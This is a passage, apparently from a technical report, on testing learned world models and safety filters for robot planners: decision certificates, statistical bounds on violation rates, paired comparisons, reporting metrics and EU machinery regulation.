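Held-out recordings test the world model on actions that the recorded controller chose. The planner chooses others, and it favours those the model overrates. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a paired-candidate protocol. The engineer takes one starting state and a fixed set of plans, and scores every plan twice, once in the learned model and once in an independent simulator or on a test rig where the plans can do no harm. Here is a made-up result for four ways to lift the bag:

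| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted outcome | Real reward | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Safe | 10 | Spill |
| B | 8 | Safe | 8 | Safe |
| C | 9 | Spill | 9 | Safe |
| D | 5 | Safe | 4 | Safe |

The planner chooses A and spills the sweets. The model was wrong about C too, but that error only reduces the reward. Wang and colleagues want test reports to count these "false-safe" and "false-unsafe" errors separately. They also ask for the rank correlation between predicted and real scores, and for the selection regret, which is the real score of the best permitted plan minus that of the chosen plan.

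In this example, the rank correlation of the rewards is a perfect 1, and the regret is 9 − 10 = −1, as if the planner had done better than the best permitted plan. Both numbers look excellent because neither accounts for the spill. An engineer who reports regret has to subtract a large penalty from the plan's reward for each violation before calculating it, or else read the regret only alongside the false-safe count.

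The protocol can't reveal a good plan that isn't in the set. Wang and colleagues therefore ask how often the planner's search proposes a safe plan that is known to exist, and how often it finds no acceptable plan at all. They also ask what the robot does when no plan is found, since a planner may have a good record because it stops often. They recommend the protocol but found no established version of it in the work they reviewed.

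### Certifying a model by its decisions

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, judge a world model by the decisions it leads to, using only the recorded data. Their models predict video, and their method, CURE, compares the planner with every fixed action b, meaning a rule that takes b in every scene. The certificate for b is

Cert_b = E[ û(planner) − û(b) ] − ε ‖α_b − α_π‖.

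The first term is the model's prediction of the planner's advantage over b, averaged over scenes. The second term subtracts an allowance for possible error in that prediction. ε is the model's error when it compares actions, estimated on held-out clips. The weight α_π is the planner's probability of choosing an action divided by how often the recorded controller chose it, and α_b is the same ratio for the rule that always takes b. The double bars stand for the root mean square over the recorded data.

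Suppose the planner always lifts the bag slowly, and 90% of the recorded lifts were slow and 10% fast. The distance between the two sets of weights is then √(1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or about 3.3. With ε = 0.05, the deduction is 0.17, so a predicted advantage of 0.3 over fast lifting leaves a certificate of 0.13. If only 1% of the lifts had been fast, the distance would be about 10, the deduction 0.5, and the certificate −0.2.

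A model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every b, where τ is a tolerance that the engineer chooses. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train three versions of the model and compute their certificates. One version trains in the ordinary way, one gives extra weight to rarely recorded actions, and one then trains further with the weight on the actions the planner prefers.
2. If no version passes, record new clips of the actions that the log lacks, retrain, and start again.
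3. Otherwise keep the version with the largest margin.
4. In each new scene, check whether other actions score within 2ε of the best one. If so, simulate those actions more often, or record more clips if the log contains too few of them.

The second step gives the number of missing clips. With 10,000 clips, ten possible actions and a limit of 20 on the weights, each action needs at least 1/(10 × 20) of the clips, or 50. An action with ten clips needs 40 more.

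Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues tested the certificate on simulated tabletop pushing, with regret scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. A version of the certificate for single scenes approved 22% of the decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The sharpness of the predicted videos was not a good reason to trust a plan. When they instead approved the 22% of decisions with the sharpest videos, by a standard measure of image quality, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

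The certificate is also conservative. It passed only 37% of decisions when the log covered the needed actions well, although the planner's choices there were already close to the best. The correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 across all models but only −0.40 within a single trained model, which is the relevant figure for an engineer testing one finished robot.

The certificate's main limitation for safety is that it bounds regret, not violations. If a violation lowers utility by one unit and happens in 2% of scenes, the average loss is 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. The certificate can also fail for a harmless reason. In the example with few fast lifts, it fails because fast lifting might be better than the planner's slow lifts, but no one is harmed if the robot keeps lifting slowly. An engineer can use CURE to find where the log has too little data, but needs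 separate evidence on violations.

### How many clean episodes are enough

The finished system has to be tested in closed loop, with the planner, filter, monitor and fallback controller all running together. Testing should start in a simulator, which can run thousands of episodes without breaking anything.

If the true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

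p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 30 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At 100 seconds per episode, that is 8.3 and 83 hours of operation, not counting resets. Even a 1% rate may be far too high, because a robot running such episodes without a break would commit a violation every 2.8 hours on average.

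A good robot can fail this test by bad luck. If its true violation rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, it has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 episodes. The engineer can instead plan to run 473 episodes and allow one violation, which supports the same claim. The same robot would pass that test 92% of the time.

The engineer has to choose the number of episodes and the number of violations allowed before testing starts. If the engineer plans 299 episodes with no violations, sees one, and then extends the test to 473 episodes, allowing that one violation, the robot has two ways to pass. For a robot whose true violation rate is exactly 1%, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Repairing the robot after a violation and continuing the old count is worse, because the earlier episodes tested a different system.

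This arithmetic assumes that the test episodes resemble real use. Three hundred lifts from the same three starting positions are weak evidence about lifts from a fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for ordinary operation, natural changes such as new lighting, rare hazards, and deliberate attacks, because a single average would depend on how many of each the engineer included. They also recommend injecting faults, such as a delayed alarm, a broken sensor, a disabled monitor, or an unavailable backup controller. All of these are easy to arrange in a simulator. But the simulator may leave out the same physics as the learned model, so 2,995 simulated episodes without a failure show a failure rate below 0.1% only in the simulator.

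### Comparing two versions

Engineers often want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. Running both on the same layouts, with the same starting positions and obstacles, can answer this with fewer episodes than running them on separate layouts, as in Younger's comparison of planners. Suppose the old version violates a safety constraint in 20 of 100 layouts and the new one in 12. If the versions were equally safe and each had been tested on its own set of layouts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

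Suppose both versions were tested on the same layouts, and both failed in 11 of them. The old version then failed alone in nine layouts and the new one in one. Layouts where both succeeded or both failed don't show which version is safer, so the comparison uses only the other ten. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. On hardware, the engineer can mark the starting positions on the table and alternate between the versions, so that wear and changing light affect both.

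Pairing doesn't remove differences between training runs. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can behave quite differently. If one training run in five yields a poor model, an engineer who trains once will probably get a good one and credit the method for it. Even with five runs, there is a one-in-three chance that none yields a poor model, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For judging the method, sixty episodes on each of five models are therefore closer to five results than to 300. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues repeated each result over 20 random seeds and used a small model to make this practical.

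To decide whether one particular robot is safe enough, the engineer has to test the model installed on it, not rely on an average over other models. Training several models and keeping the one with the best test results can make the chosen model look safer than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true violation rate of 5%, and each runs 30 episodes. The chance that at least one of them has no violations is 91%. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen model again and judge it only on the new episodes.

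### What to report together

A robot that never moves will easily complete 299 clean episodes. The table uses made-up data to compare it with a working robot in 300 attempts to lift the bag.

| | Holds still | Lifts the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 0 | 3 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 255 |
| Steps that the filter changed | 0% | 4% |
| Steps without an acceptable plan | 0% | 2% |
| Longest computing time per step | 0 ms | 60 ms |

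The idle robot scores best on four of the five measures, and only its task success is poor. Less extreme cases occur in real tests, such as the switching filter that prevented every spill but held the bag down in 62% of attempts.

The other measures show how the robot achieved its result. If the filter changes many steps, the planner depends on it, and the engineer should test what happens when the filter fails. Running the same layouts with the filter switched off shows how much of the safety comes from the planner. Steps without an acceptable plan matter because only the fallback then keeps the robot safe.

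Wang and colleagues ask for the distribution and worst values of both computing time and safety margins. An average computing time can hide missed deadlines. At 15 steps a second, a planner has 67 milliseconds per step. If it usually takes 40 but needs 200 in one step out of a hundred, it misses its deadline about every seven seconds. Margins are especially useful in short tests. Thirty episodes without a spill are consistent with a wide range of true spill rates, but if the toy bag's stir reached 5.9 in ten of them, with a limit of 6, the engineer already knows that something is wrong.

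### Moving to hardware

During tests on the real robot, something other than the learned system has to prevent serious harm. Mechanical end stops, a speed limit in the motor drives and a person with a stop button are options that don't depend on the camera. A filter that uses the planner's camera and latent state doesn't qualify, because Wang and colleagues point out that one corrupted camera stream can defeat both the planner and the filter. They recommend testing first on replayed recordings, then in simulation, and then in a restricted area with explicit rules for when a person takes over.

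Violations are harder to count when an operator can stop a run. Suppose the arm spills in 3 of 40 runs and the operator stops it in another 5. Nobody knows how those five would have ended, so the spill rate without the stops would have been between 7.5% and 20%. Leaving out those runs would give 3 in 35, or 8.6%, and would make the system look safer if the operator stepped in often. The cautious choice is to count every stop as a violation.

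After any change, the engineer has to check which results still hold. Wang and colleagues note that a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of the latent space and that a new sensor can invalidate the time limits. They propose setting pass marks beforehand, then running the old and new versions on a fixed set of regression cases.

### What machine safety asks for

People who certify industrial robots use the international standard ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition covers the robot in one part and the complete installation in another. The standard relies on safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes too close or limiting speed and contact force, and requires a stated reliability for them. A common requirement is performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

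Showing that by running the robot would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years. The 299 clean episodes above, which last 8.3 hours, only show that the rate is below 0.36 per hour, a bound about 360,000 times the limit. For a conventional safety function, engineers instead calculate reliability from the failure rates of its parts and from how well a second channel detects a fault in the first. That calculation doesn't work for a failure classifier, because the classifier can give a torn bag a positive score when no part has broken, and a second copy of the same network would give the same score.

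The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk of injury or damage to health. A learned rule against spilling sweets protects nobody's health, so it isn't a safety function, and the engineer may rely on it as far as the customer tolerates spills. The same network would be a safety function if the robot carried hot soup and a person were at the table.

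Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists safety components that perform a safety function by machine learning and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", along with machines with such systems built in. A third party must assess these products, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Part B includes conventional logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (MEG, 2026). In April 2026, the first decision citing such standards under the new regulation was still to come.

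People disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a network trained on recordings and then frozen. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define the term technically, and warns that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. A manufacturer therefore can't count on a frozen network being exempt. The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the guide is due in the last quarter of 2026 and that only draft chapters are available so far.

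The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even in a learning phase. These requirements are easier to meet with a robot trained on a closed dataset than with one that keeps training at the customer's site. The control system of a self-evolving machine must be designed never to make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The design must also provide for recording data on how the safety software reaches its decisions and keeping that data for one year. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a standard industrial arm isn't exempt just because a laboratory bought it.

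The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reprints the amendments, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply to machines directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Which part carries the safety claim

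The European Union's text requires the manufacturer first to remove the hazard or make it as small as possible by design, then to guard against what remains, and finally to warn users about the rest. The manufacturer of a robot that carries soup would therefore have to use a lid before relying on any classifier.

Where speed, force or space determines how badly someone can get hurt, the safety claim should be based on a conventional limit. The cart from the earlier examples can stop within 1 m on a slippery floor if it drives no faster than 1.24 m/s and reacts within half a second. A speed limiter and a laser scanner that reliably detects people at that distance can enforce this without a world model. The learned constraint can then steer the cart around puddles and away from people, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the network fails, the cart brakes more often but still stops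 in time.

Limits on speed and force don't help when the danger comes from something else. For example, a robot arm can pour hot soup over someone's hand slowly and without any force. If the soup can't be covered with a lid, a limit on space can still work, such as a guard that keeps people out of reach while the arm pours.

A learned constraint could serve as a safety function in a narrow set of cases. The networks would have to be frozen and the task space small enough to sample thoroughly. The constraint should only be able to stop or slow the robot, and stopping would have to be safe in every state. The injury it prevents should be minor enough that a failure rate measurable in a few thousand test episodes is acceptable. The manufacturer should also expect a third-party assessment. A robot that sorts soft parcels at walking pace might meet these conditions. The task with the pan of wax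 on the hotplate doesn't, because stopping there isn't safe.
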